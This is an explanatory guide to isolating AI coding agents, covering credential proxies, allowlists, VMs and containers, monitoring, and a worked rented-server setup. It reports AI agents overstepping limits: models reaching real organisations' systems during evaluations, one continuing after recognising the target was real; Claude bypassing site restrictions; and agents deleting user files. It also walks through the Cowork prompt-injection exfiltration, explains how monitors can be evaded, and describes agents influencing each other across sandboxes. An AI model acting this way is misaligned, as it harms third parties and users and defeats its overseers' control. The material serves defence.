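Cloudflare's system does not need a placeholder because a function outside the sandbox adds the real credential. The developer writes a short function for each host. When the agent sends GitHub a request without a credential, for example, the function attaches one and forwards the request. The function can look up a different key for each sandbox, and the developer can change the rules while the agent is working. A replacement key takes effect with the next request. Cloudflare's *Sandbox SDK 1.0* keeps this design in the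 current version of the company's toolkit. Vercel, another hosting company, has a simpler version in which its firewall adds the key to any request for a chosen domain.

OpenAI's system is closer to Deno's. It is part of a hosted agent service that *Introducing the Agents API* presented as a public beta. The developer stores a credential, such as a GitHub token, in a *vault*. The agent's environment gets a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the token when a request leaves for GitHub. One list names the hosts that the sandbox may contact, and another names the hosts that may receive the token. A sandbox could therefore contact both GitHub and a site for downloading libraries, but only GitHub would get the token.

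The placeholder method does not work for every service. Some services require the program to sign each request with the key instead of sending the key itself, and a signature calculated from a placeholder would be wrong. OpenAI tells developers to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a tool that asks the application to perform the operation. Docker's *Credentials* mentions two other difficult cases, in which the agent checks the key's format when it starts or the key belongs in the request's body instead of its header. An experimental Docker command handles both by letting the developer choose what the placeholder looks like.

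Credential changes also take effect more slowly with OpenAI's vaults than with Cloudflare's functions. Only new sessions receive a replacement token. Deleting a token from the vault doesn't stop a running session or cancel the token at GitHub, so a developer who suspects a leak has to do both separately.

Claude Code's hosted sessions use a proxy that handles only GitHub but enforces more rules. Git, the program that sends code to GitHub, has a limited credential inside the VM. The proxy checks this credential and swaps it for the user's real token. It lets Git upload changes only to the session's current branch (a separate line of work in a repository). Requests to GitHub's programming interface can reach only the repositories that the user attached to the session. The agent therefore can't overwrite the main version of the code from another branch or read private repositories the user hasn't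 attached, even though the user's own token allows both.

For every other service, these sessions have no dedicated place to store secrets. A user can put a key in an environment variable, but Anthropic advises against this, and the agent and everyone else who uses that environment can read the key. A GitHub token set this way also bypasses the swap, because it goes into the environment unchanged. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a separate service for developers, has vaults for storing secrets.

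A proxy can also keep the login for the model out of the environment, which was the one secret left in Stapelberg's VMs. Docker's *Secrets* lists model providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose keys Docker holds outside the sandbox. Claude Code or Codex can then use the keys without reading them.

### What a proxy cannot stop

A proxy prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. If the proxy supplies a GitHub token that can delete repositories, the agent can delete repositories. So can any other program in the environment, including a malicious library the agent has just installed, because the proxy normally checks where a request is going, not which program sent it. *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, wal.sh's comparison of several such systems, says the key "binds to a destination, not to a process".

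In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. If a proxy had held the credentials, Claude would have had nothing useful to send. But a prompt that asked Claude to delete the employee's cloud files could still have worked, because the proxy would have supplied the credentials for that kind of request.

The proxy still shortens the attack. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until somebody notices and cancels it. A key behind a proxy works only for requests from inside the environment, so the attacker loses access to it when the owner deletes the environment.

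Some proxies can also refuse particular requests to a permitted service. An example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* rejects everything except GET requests, which programs normally use to fetch information rather than change it. This blocks most deletions and purchases, but it also blocks much legitimate work, and an agent can still send some data out in the address of a GET request. Claude Code's rule about branches is more precise because Anthropic wrote it for one service. Few developers will write such rules for every service they use, and for the rest it is easier to put a key with limited permissions behind the proxy.

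### No network, some of it, or all of it

Network access is a separate decision from credentials, because an agent with no keys at all can still send out the files it has. The owner can block the network completely, permit only the addresses on an egress allowlist, or leave it open. Hosted services start from quite different defaults:

| Service | Default while the agent works |
|---|---|
| Codex cloud tasks | No internet access |
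| Claude Code cloud sessions | Allowlist of about 200 entries |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes (Agents API) | Open |
| Deno Sandbox | Open |

OpenAI handles network access differently in two of its products. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex has full internet access while setup scripts install the project's libraries, then loses it before the agent starts. OpenAI does this for security, and gives the example of a bug report containing a script that would send the user's latest code change to a stranger's server if the agent ran it. In the Agents API, OpenAI leaves the network open unless the developer disables it or lists up to 100 permitted hosts. Customers of the API are developers building their own products, who may need access to any site, but a developer who assumes it works like Codex could leave the network open by mistake.

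In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the access setting called None still lets the agent reach its model, GitHub through the proxy, and any outside services the user has connected through Anthropic's servers. A user who chose None because the project contained confidential files would also need to disconnect the connected services.

Blocking the network suits jobs whose materials all fit in the environment. In a small example from OpenAI's documentation, an agent adds up three numbers from a file and saves the total with the network disabled. Coding usually needs libraries, but the agent may need to download them only at the beginning. Cloudflare's sample code permits GitHub and npm, a site for JavaScript libraries, while the sandbox installs what it needs, and then blocks all web requests. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another library, somebody has to reopen the network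 or start again.

An allowlist avoids that interruption, but OpenAI says that finding the correct addresses may take "some trial and error". It offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need. Codex users can also limit the agent to GET and two similar kinds of request, which has much the same benefits and drawbacks as in Cloudflare's example.

An open network makes sense when part of the lethal trifecta is missing, as in Stapelberg's Emacs VM. The agent can still cause trouble on other people's systems, which is one reason to prefer an allowlist when the job permits.

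### The Cowork leak

An allowlist can work as designed and still let data out, as Anthropic found with Cowork. Cowork's VM could contact only approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork uses to reach its model.

In January 2026, within days of Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that used this address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, which Claude followed, uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage. The allowlist proxy let the files through because the destination was Anthropic's address. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, the user did not have to approve anything.

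Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the weakness to an October 2025 report about Claude Code. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness but not fixed it. Anthropic had told users to avoid giving the agent access to files with sensitive information. That advice is reasonable for a programmer with a folder of public code, but much harder to follow in a product for office work, where the files people want help with are often sensitive. Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that by 16 January the company was updating Cowork's VM.

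Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing an address allows everything that anyone can do there. Anthropic had approved its API so that Cowork could reach the model, which also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

For the same reason, long allowlists can protect less than they appear to. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers, who may include an attacker, run their own storage and programs. The list still stops an agent from reaching arbitrary websites, and Anthropic runs the traffic through a further filter, but an owner with confidential code would do better to choose the Custom setting and list only the few addresses the project needs. For each address, it helps to ask whether a stranger could have an account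 there and whether the agent could send anything to it.

Cowork could not block Anthropic's address, so Anthropic added a check on whose account each request used. A proxy inside the virtual machine (VM) intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its own servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, the proxy shares the VM with the code it has to control, so it may be easier to tamper with than a proxy outside.

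Anthropic also points out that its own engineers had written the proxy that failed, while the standard software that isolated its VMs and containers held up. Credential proxies and allowlists are often custom code too. A developer who needs a proxy should probably use a well-maintained one that many people have already tried to break, and test it by sending a fake secret to an address that is not on the allowlist.

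## What separates the agent from other systems, and how well does it hold?

Credential proxies and allowlists work only if the agent cannot bypass them. On an ordinary computer it often can, because its commands run with the user's permissions. Those commands therefore need to be confined, and the options range from a few operating system rules to a separate computer.

Isolated environments differ mainly in which kernel the agent's programs use. To open a file or send data over a network, a program makes a *system call*, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. If the agent's programs make these requests to the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can expose everything on the host. If they run in a virtual machine (VM) with its own kernel, breaking that kernel only gives them control of the VM. To get further, they need another flaw, usually in the software that simulates the VM's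 hardware.

| Boundary | What the agent still shares | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel and the user's account | The user's files, or the whole host if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and its other containers |
| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a second one | The host, if an attacker gets through both |
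| MicroVM | The host's hardware, through a few simulated devices | The host and its other VMs |
| Full VM | The host's hardware, through many simulated devices | The host and its other VMs |
| Rented server (VPS) | A hosting company's hardware | The company's machine and its other customers |
| Separate physical machine | Usually a local network | Other devices on that network |

### Process restrictions and containers

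The lightest boundary is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to a program and everything it starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. It uses very little time or memory because no second system has to start. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a Linux tool of this kind, sets a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. Startup time matters if every command gets a fresh sandbox. Over 500 commands, a 10-millisecond delay adds 5 seconds, while a 200-millisecond delay adds 100 seconds.

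The user's files are still on the same disk, though, so the protection depends entirely on the rules. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, can apply such rules to the whole of Claude Code. The runtime always blocks changes to certain files that could run commands later. On Linux it lists those files at launch, so it does not protect the ones in a repository that the agent downloads afterwards.

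In a container, the agent's programs can access only the files in the image and whatever the owner adds. If the agent deletes its home directory, it deletes the container's home directory, and the owner can start a new container. The container shares the host's kernel, so there is no second kernel to boot or keep in memory.

The weakness is the shared kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, points out that a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, and recommends stronger isolation for agents that run code they have generated. The shared kernel matters much more for attacks than for mistakes, because an attacker who has tricked the agent into running a program may well be looking for kernel flaws, while an agent that deletes the wrong folder is not.

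Process restrictions are harder to rank against microVMs. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, ranks containers below microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt, which restricts processes on macOS. Under Seatbelt, the agent's programs share the host's kernel, but that kernel also limits what they may do. Prasakis thinks the comparison depends on the threat and deserves its own study.

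### gVisor

gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles many of them itself, so the agent's programs can reach much less of the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service, with a file system that lasts for one session. None of that code runs on the user's computer. The boundary is there to protect Anthropic's servers and to keep its customers apart.

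*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by roughly 20 to 40%. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so the delay for one connection is at most 1% of the reply time. The paper also considers the slower file reads unimportant, because the agent is not waiting for files while the model generates a reply.

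That is reasonable for an agent that mostly answers messages, but a coding agent may compile a large project many times in an afternoon, and each minute spent reading files would become 72 to 84 seconds. According to *Sandlock*, gVisor can also cause compatibility problems with build tools that depend on the exact behavior of system calls. Anyone planning to use it for coding should try the project's own build first.

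### MicroVMs and full VMs

Firecracker is the best-known program for running microVMs. Amazon uses it for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code, and E2B and Vercel use microVMs for their agent sandboxes. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system for running agents in Firecracker, cites the 2020 Firecracker paper for boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The system's designers wanted a separate VM for each job and considered Firecracker the strongest boundary that starts quickly enough.

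Booting is no longer the main delay for many agents. *Readie* (2026) attributes the long start-up times of existing sandboxes to loading what the code needs, such as libraries and datasets. Readie saves snapshots of memory with those libraries already loaded and learns which snapshots are worth keeping. This shortened both start-up and total running time in an evaluation on 15,000 scripts. Keeping a pool of environments running in advance can also hide the delay, but they use memory while idle.

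Memory is the bigger cost for a company that hosts thousands of agents. Wu and colleagues explain why in their paper on Tide. While an agent waits for its model, its microVM does almost nothing. When the agent runs a tool, such as a program that analyses a large file, memory use jumps by an amount nobody can predict, because the model has only just chosen the tool. The host supplies the extra memory and often does not get it back when the tool finishes.

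Tide keeps the memory of the harness apart from the memory of each tool. During a long wait for the model, the host moves the harness's memory to disk and brings it back when the reply arrives. After a tool exits, the host discards the tool's memory altogether. Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six tasks with three coding agents and compared Tide with ordinary Firecracker:

| Agent | Reduction in memory | Increase in harness time |
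|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

If the middle figure applied to all of a host's memory, a machine with room for 100 agents could hold about 170. The real gain would be smaller, because the figures leave out memory that was already in use when each replay began. The figures also come from only one recorded run for each combination of task and agent. Still, a large part of the memory overhead of microVMs seems avoidable.

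Stapelberg's VMs have 4 GB each, so four of them could use all the memory on a 16 GB laptop.

A full VM simulates many more devices than a microVM, such as sound and USB, and boots a complete operating system. It can run almost any software, but the extra devices add code that may contain flaws. Cowork originally ran in a full VM, built on the virtualisation software that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. For most individuals, keeping the software up to date matters more for security than the choice between a microVM and a full VM.

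### Rented servers and separate machines

A VPS is also a VM, but the host belongs to a hosting company. The one ma.ttias.be describes took a minute to start, far longer than a microVM, though the delay hardly matters for an agent that works for hours. An agent that escaped from it would reach the hosting company's machine and perhaps other customers, which would be serious for them, but it would not be on the owner's laptop.

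The owner can easily undo this separation. A server that holds a key to the laptop can log in to it, and some SSH settings let a server use the laptop's keys while the owner is connected. Connections should go only from the laptop to the server.

A separate physical machine removes the shared hardware as well, so the agent has no VM software to break through. But the machine is probably on the same home or office network as the owner's other devices, and the agent may be able to reach other computers, a network drive or the router's settings page. Many home routers offer a guest network that keeps its devices away from the rest, and the agent's machine belongs there. Reinstalling a spare computer also takes longer than recreating a VM.

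Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and only 26 (38.2%) currently used any kind of sandbox. Of these 26, who could choose several answers, 12 used Docker's product, nine used a full VM and two used a separate machine. Another 35 had never used a sandbox, mostly because they had never considered it. The survey was informal. A third of the 68 worked in security, so sandbox use among all agent users is probably lower.

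Users complained more about inconvenience than about speed. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about getting the network to work, and seven about sharing files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

Prasakis wrote SideKernel to remove these annoyances. In 23 tests of built-in features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while three other products passed 12. Prasakis also ran the tests, which measure convenience, not resistance to attack. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

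### Shared folders

The easiest way to get files into a VM is to share a folder from the host. When the agent changes that folder, it changes the owner's real files, and the VM's separate kernel doesn't prevent this. Cowork was running inside a VM when it deleted Davidov's family photos, which it could do because the VM had access to the folder that held them.

SideKernel automatically shares the folder where the user starts it, and the paper acknowledges that the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. Prasakis admits that this looks contrary to standard security practice, but chose it because a coding agent on the host already works that way. The risk may be acceptable for a project with a copy on GitHub. If the user starts SideKernel in the home directory, however, the agent can access everything there, and the microVM protects very little.

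Cowork now lets users share a folder as read only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last option would have kept the photos from being deleted, but an agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. A safer arrangement is to share the originals as read-only and give the agent a second, empty folder for its results.

Software that enforces these limits has to account for *symbolic links*, small files that point to other locations, because a link inside a folder can lead outside it. Anthropic warns developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. Even then, a file the agent has changed inside the folder may do harm later, when somebody opens or runs it on the host.

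Other connections have similar effects. SideKernel makes any network service that the agent starts available on the Mac, which is useful for previewing a website but also lets a malicious agent offer harmful services to the host. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages. The instructions changed what the other agents did, even though the sandboxes were otherwise isolated from each other.

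An agent can use a permitted service to run code on another computer. Willison asked Claude, in a hosted Claude Code session, to try out a program that runs microVMs. The session was itself running in a Firecracker microVM that could not start other VMs inside it, so Claude set up a temporary job on GitHub's servers, ran the tests there and collected the results. Because that job ran outside the session's microVM, an owner who allows an agent to start jobs elsewhere also has to consider what those jobs can reach.

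### The whole agent inside, or only its commands

An owner can put the whole agent behind the boundary or only the commands it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Its file-editing tools and any add-on programs that provide further tools run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs, and tells users who turn off all permission prompts to put the entire program in a container, a VM or the sandbox runtime.

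When a sandbox confines only the agent's commands, the harness runs outside it and decides whether to confine each command. A prompt injection or a tired user who clicks "allow" can get a command to run without the sandbox. The harness also reads files that a stranger may have written. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for that agreement. If the whole agent had been in a VM with no private data, the code would have started inside the VM.

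The first version of Cowork put everything inside the VM. Claude ran there as an ordinary user of a Linux system, with no sign that it was in a sandbox. No process outside the VM had the authority to grant an exception, so neither Claude nor an attacker could obtain one.

When the agent loop ran inside the VM, Cowork did not work at all if the VM failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM but kept code execution inside, so Claude can still answer when the VM crashes. Anthropic thinks this made little difference to security, because the VM still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

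That judgement seems right as long as the harness outside the VM does very little itself. It has to send every command to the VM and treat whatever comes back as untrusted text. A flaw in the harness is now a flaw in a program on the user's own computer. But the harness can keep the model login where the agent's commands cannot read it, which was one reason Anthropic redesigned its Managed Agents in a similar way.

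Anthropic also moved local add-on tools out of Cowork's VM. They were hard to inspect there, broke when the VM changed, and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the host, such as a database. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install. This gives up more isolation than moving the agent loop did, since an add-on may be able to do things on the host that the agent's own code cannot. Companies can decide which add-ons their employees may use.

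The simplest setup for one person with a rented server is to run the whole agent there. If something breaks, the owner can log in to the server or replace it. A company with many users has more reason to separate the two parts, and more engineers to look after the harness.

### What the host cannot see

Many companies install *endpoint detection* software on employees' computers to look for signs of an intrusion, such as a program that searches for passwords or deletes thousands of files. The software detects these events largely through the host's kernel. Programs in a VM make their system calls to the VM's own kernel, so the VM appears to the software on the host as a single process that uses a lot of memory and is sometimes busy, whether the agent is compiling a program or looking for credentials.

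Cowork's business customers complained about this gap, and Anthropic advises others who build such products to discuss it with customers' security teams early.

Ordinary containers isolate an agent less strongly than VMs do, but they are easier to monitor. All of a container's processes are visible from a Linux host because the container uses the host's kernel. A VM's processes are not visible in this way, but the host can still record changes to shared folders and the addresses that the VM contacts. Docker Sandboxes lists the domains that each sandbox has contacted, and was the only product in Prasakis's comparison to do so. SideKernel does not keep a record of contacted domains.

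A company can also install its monitoring software inside the VM. An agent with administrator rights there could switch it off, so the software should send each record out of the VM immediately, and someone should investigate if records suddenly stop arriving. For a hobbyist's server with only public code, the hosting company's traffic graph and spending alerts may be enough.

### What the laboratories learned

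In a 2026 test, an off-the-shelf VM did not reliably contain a model skilled at hacking (Schneier, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). This matters most to AI laboratories, which deliberately test such models with the usual safeguards switched off. Other people also have reason to keep anything valuable off the host as well as the VM, so that an agent that escapes finds little to take.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained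 unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, so this happened without any boundary breaking. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, they mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

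In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The models' judgement could not make up for the missing isolation either. One model realised that its target was real and continued anyway. Another suspected this but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

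Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the count to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

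In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that watches for a model probing the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. When it checked recent evaluations in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources, but it found several wrong settings that models had used. None of these had led to damage outside the sandboxes.

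Agents can also misuse access that people grant them on purpose. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which it was meant to have access. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. The company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

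OpenAI similarly now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a decision that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, connects with a series of incidents. The company set out the new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. These details come from the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

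Thirty-five seconds is short compared with a run that lasts for hours, and stopping agents within that time could have limited most of the summer's incidents. But an agent can still do a lot of damage in thirty-five seconds. Claude Code wiped the Mac in December 2025 in only seconds. The count also starts when someone orders the stop, which can't happen until somebody notices a problem, and in Anthropic's earliest cases that took about three months.

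### Choosing a boundary and testing it

Any of these boundaries can stop most accidents, provided the owner does not share valuable folders with the agent. A container is usually enough for someone who works on trusted code and worries about mistaken deletions. If the agent reads strangers' web pages and installs their software, an attacker may be able to run code, so a microVM or a rented server is a better choice. Hosted services that run agents for many customers on one machine need at least gVisor or a microVM, because customers have no reason to trust each other. An agent that is good at hacking needs to run on hardware that holds nothing else of value and has no route to other networks, with someone watching it.

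A stronger boundary does not protect outsiders if the network is open. An agent on a separate computer with full internet access can attack a stranger's website just as well as an agent in a container with the same access. Only limits on the network, or on the accounts the agent can use, reduce that risk.

None of this helps if the boundary is not in place, and a misconfigured system often looks just like a correctly configured one. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for instance, starts even if the owner's settings file is missing, and falls back on strict built-in rules. Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their own settings have loaded. A missing file is fairly harmless here because the built-in rules block the network. Irregular's environments instead allowed network access that should have been blocked, and apparently nobody had checked.

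Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. The model should first look for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it should stop and report. The testers should also make sure the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another way.

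The company now also advises writing "You should not access the internet" in the instructions rather than "You do not have internet access". The second wording is false if somebody has left the connection on, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for a fictional one.

An individual can do a simpler version in a few minutes. Before an unattended run, a short script inside the environment tries to reach a website that should be blocked and another device on the local network, and to read a harmless file that the owner has placed on the host outside any shared folder. All three attempts should fail. The script also tries to contact the model provider, which should succeed. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the failures to reach the website and the other device are not evidence that the boundary works.

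The test script should run again after every change to the environment, and the agent should start only if it passes. Anyone who rents the environment from another company needs the test just as much, because the supplier may mean something different by "isolated".

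## How is a disposable environment built and rebuilt?

An owner who expects to delete an environment needs a quick way to make another one. Usually, the owner writes a recipe, a file that lists what the environment should contain, and a program builds the environment from it. The recipe can be shorter than a page.

### A rented server from start to deletion

Suppose a developer wants Codex to fix the failing tests in a small Python project. The developer rents a server from DigitalOcean, a hosting company, for an afternoon and deletes it afterwards. Other hosting companies have equivalent commands for renting and deleting servers.

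The developer first chooses a size and an image. A coding agent needs little computing power because its model runs elsewhere. For OpenCode, another coding agent, DigitalOcean recommends 2 GB of memory and two virtual processors. The project's tests may need more, so this example uses 4 GB. The image is plain Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux. Some images come with an agent already installed, such as the one in DigitalOcean's *Codex CLI*. That image saves a few minutes, but it is set up for DigitalOcean's own model service, and the company decides which versions it contains.

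Ubuntu's server images include cloud-init, a program that reads a configuration file when a machine starts for the first time and sets the machine up accordingly. The developer saves this file on the laptop as `agent.yaml`:

```yaml
#cloud-config
users:
  - name: agent
    shell: /bin/bash
    ssh_authorized_keys:
      - ssh-ed25519 AAAA... the developer's public key
packages: [git, tmux, ufw, bubblewrap, python3-venv, nodejs, npm]
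runcmd:
  - npm install -g @openai/codex@VERSION
  - ufw allow 22/tcp
  - ufw --force enable
```

The file creates a user called `agent`, installs some tools and a specific version of Codex, and starts a firewall that rejects every incoming connection except SSH logins. Words in capitals, here and below, are placeholders.

The `agent` user has no administrator rights. Only the developer has them, through the separate `root` account. metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode*, a guide to running agents in VMs on Linux servers, uses a similar file but lets its user run anything as administrator without a password. That is convenient if the agent needs to install system software, and the server holds little it could damage. But an agent with those rights can switch off the firewall.

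According to cloud-init's *User data formats*, the user data file can hold about 16 KB, which is plenty here. It should never contain passwords or keys, because cloud-init keeps a copy on the server, according to a guide in Debian's source archive.

One command creates the server and hands it the file:

```
doctl compute droplet create agent-job --image ubuntu-24-04-x64 \
  --size s-2vcpu-4gb --region fra1 --ssh-keys KEY_ID \
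  --user-data-file agent.yaml --wait
```

The server accepts logins before it is ready, since cloud-init installs packages near the end of the boot process (cloud-init's *Boot Stages* gives the order). claude-code-hetzner-vps' *Claude Code That Never Sleeps*, the guide to a free tool that automates a similar setup, tells users to wait about two minutes. It is more reliable to ask cloud-init, which the next commands do before they copy in the project and install its libraries:

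```
ssh root@SERVER cloud-init status --wait
git archive HEAD | ssh agent@SERVER 'mkdir project && tar -x -C project'
ssh agent@SERVER 'cd project && git init -q && git add -A &&
  git -c user.name=dev -c user.email=dev@localhost commit -qm start'
ssh agent@SERVER 'python3 -m venv venv &&
  venv/bin/pip install -r project/requirements.txt'
```

`git archive` exports only the files in the latest commit. It leaves out uncommitted files, such as a settings file containing keys, and the project's history, which may still contain deleted passwords. The third command records the starting state so that the developer can later see what the agent changed.

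Installing libraries can run a stranger's code. metachris.dev's *Sandbox Your AI Dev Tools* points out that Python and JavaScript packages, and all the packages they depend on, may run scripts during installation. At this stage the server has no keys for these scripts to steal.

Codex can now restrict the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a mode called `workspace-write`, in which the commands that Codex runs have no network access and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. Codex itself can still contact its model. Two commands, run in the project folder on the server, check this:

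```
codex sandbox linux ls
codex sandbox linux curl -sI pypi.org
```

The first should list the project's files and the second should fail. If both fail, the sandbox is not starting. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts a kernel feature that the sandbox relies on, so the sandbox may need an extra profile for AppArmor, Ubuntu's system for limiting what programs can do.

Some jobs need a particular site, for instance to download another library halfway through. The developer can then permit that site in Codex's configuration file:

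```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "pypi.org" = "allow", "files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow" }
```

Both parts are necessary. With `network_access` on and the proxy off, the agent's commands can connect to any address.

Before adding a key, the developer shuts the server down, saves a snapshot of it and starts it again:

```
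ssh root@SERVER shutdown -h now
doctl compute droplet-action snapshot SERVER_ID --snapshot-name clean --wait
doctl compute droplet-action power-on SERVER_ID --wait
```

The snapshot contains the project and its libraries but no credentials, and no agent has run on the server yet. If the agent does the job badly, the developer can restore the snapshot without reinstalling everything.

The server receives a key for the model only at this point. The developer created the key for this job and gave it a spending limit.

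```
ssh agent@SERVER 'codex login --with-api-key' < job-key.txt
ssh -t agent@SERVER tmux new -s job
cd project && codex exec --sandbox workspace-write "Fix the failing tests"
```

The last line runs on the server, inside tmux, a program that keeps a session going when the laptop disconnects. The developer can close the laptop and come back in the evening to collect the result:

```
ssh agent@SERVER 'cd project && git add -A &&
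  git diff --cached --binary' > result.patch
```

A single file lists every change since the starting state, and the developer reads it before applying any of them. Codex keeps the project's `.git` folder read-only during the job, so the agent should not be able to alter the record of the starting state.

The developer then revokes the key on the model provider's website. Deleting the server destroys only one copy of the key, and another may exist if something went wrong. Last of all come the server and the snapshot:

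```
doctl compute droplet delete agent-job --force
doctl compute snapshot delete SNAPSHOT_ID --force
```

### What it costs

DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing for virtual machines* lists this size of server at $0.03571 an hour, up to a maximum of $24 a month. Six hours cost about 21 cents, which is probably less than using the model will cost. A snapshot costs 6 cents per gigabyte a month until someone deletes it.

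Switching a server off instead of deleting it is an easy way to waste money. DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, which the company last checked on 17 November 2026, explains that a server costs the same when it is off because its hardware stays reserved. Someone who shuts the server down after six hours and forgets to delete it will pay the full $24 for the month.

A price rise at Hetzner, a German hosting company, has given some customers a reason to keep old servers. In June 2026, the monthly price of its CPX22 plan rose from €7.99 to €19.49, before tax and the charge for a public address, according to Hetzner's price list. The increase applied only to new orders, so a customer who deletes an old CPX22 and orders an identical one pays the new price.

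The price increase hardly matters for occasional use. At the new rate of €0.0312 an hour, the customer could run the server for about 256 hours a month before paying more than the old monthly price of €7.99. The smaller CX23 costs €0.0088 an hour, but Bitdoze's *Hetzner Cloud Pricing 2026* found that nobody could order it, or any of Hetzner's seven other low-cost plans, on 20 October. A recipe that names one company's cheapest plan may therefore need to list an alternative.

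### Where to keep the recipe, and what to pin

The file `agent.yaml` stays on the laptop, preferably under version control. If the only copy were on the server, it would disappear with the server. The agent might also be able to change the file, and any harmful line it added would return with every rebuild.

Every later fix has to go into the file as well. If the developer installs a missing library by hand, that fixes only the current server, and the next one built from the file will still lack the library. After a few months of such fixes, the server is a snowflake again, with a setup that is hard to reproduce.

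Some people let an agent write the configuration that defines the environment. Stapelberg's instructions for creating new VMs have Claude edit the configuration of the whole PC, where a few added lines could share another folder with a VM. Claude is told to build the new configuration as a check but not to deploy it, so a person has to deploy the change and can read it first.

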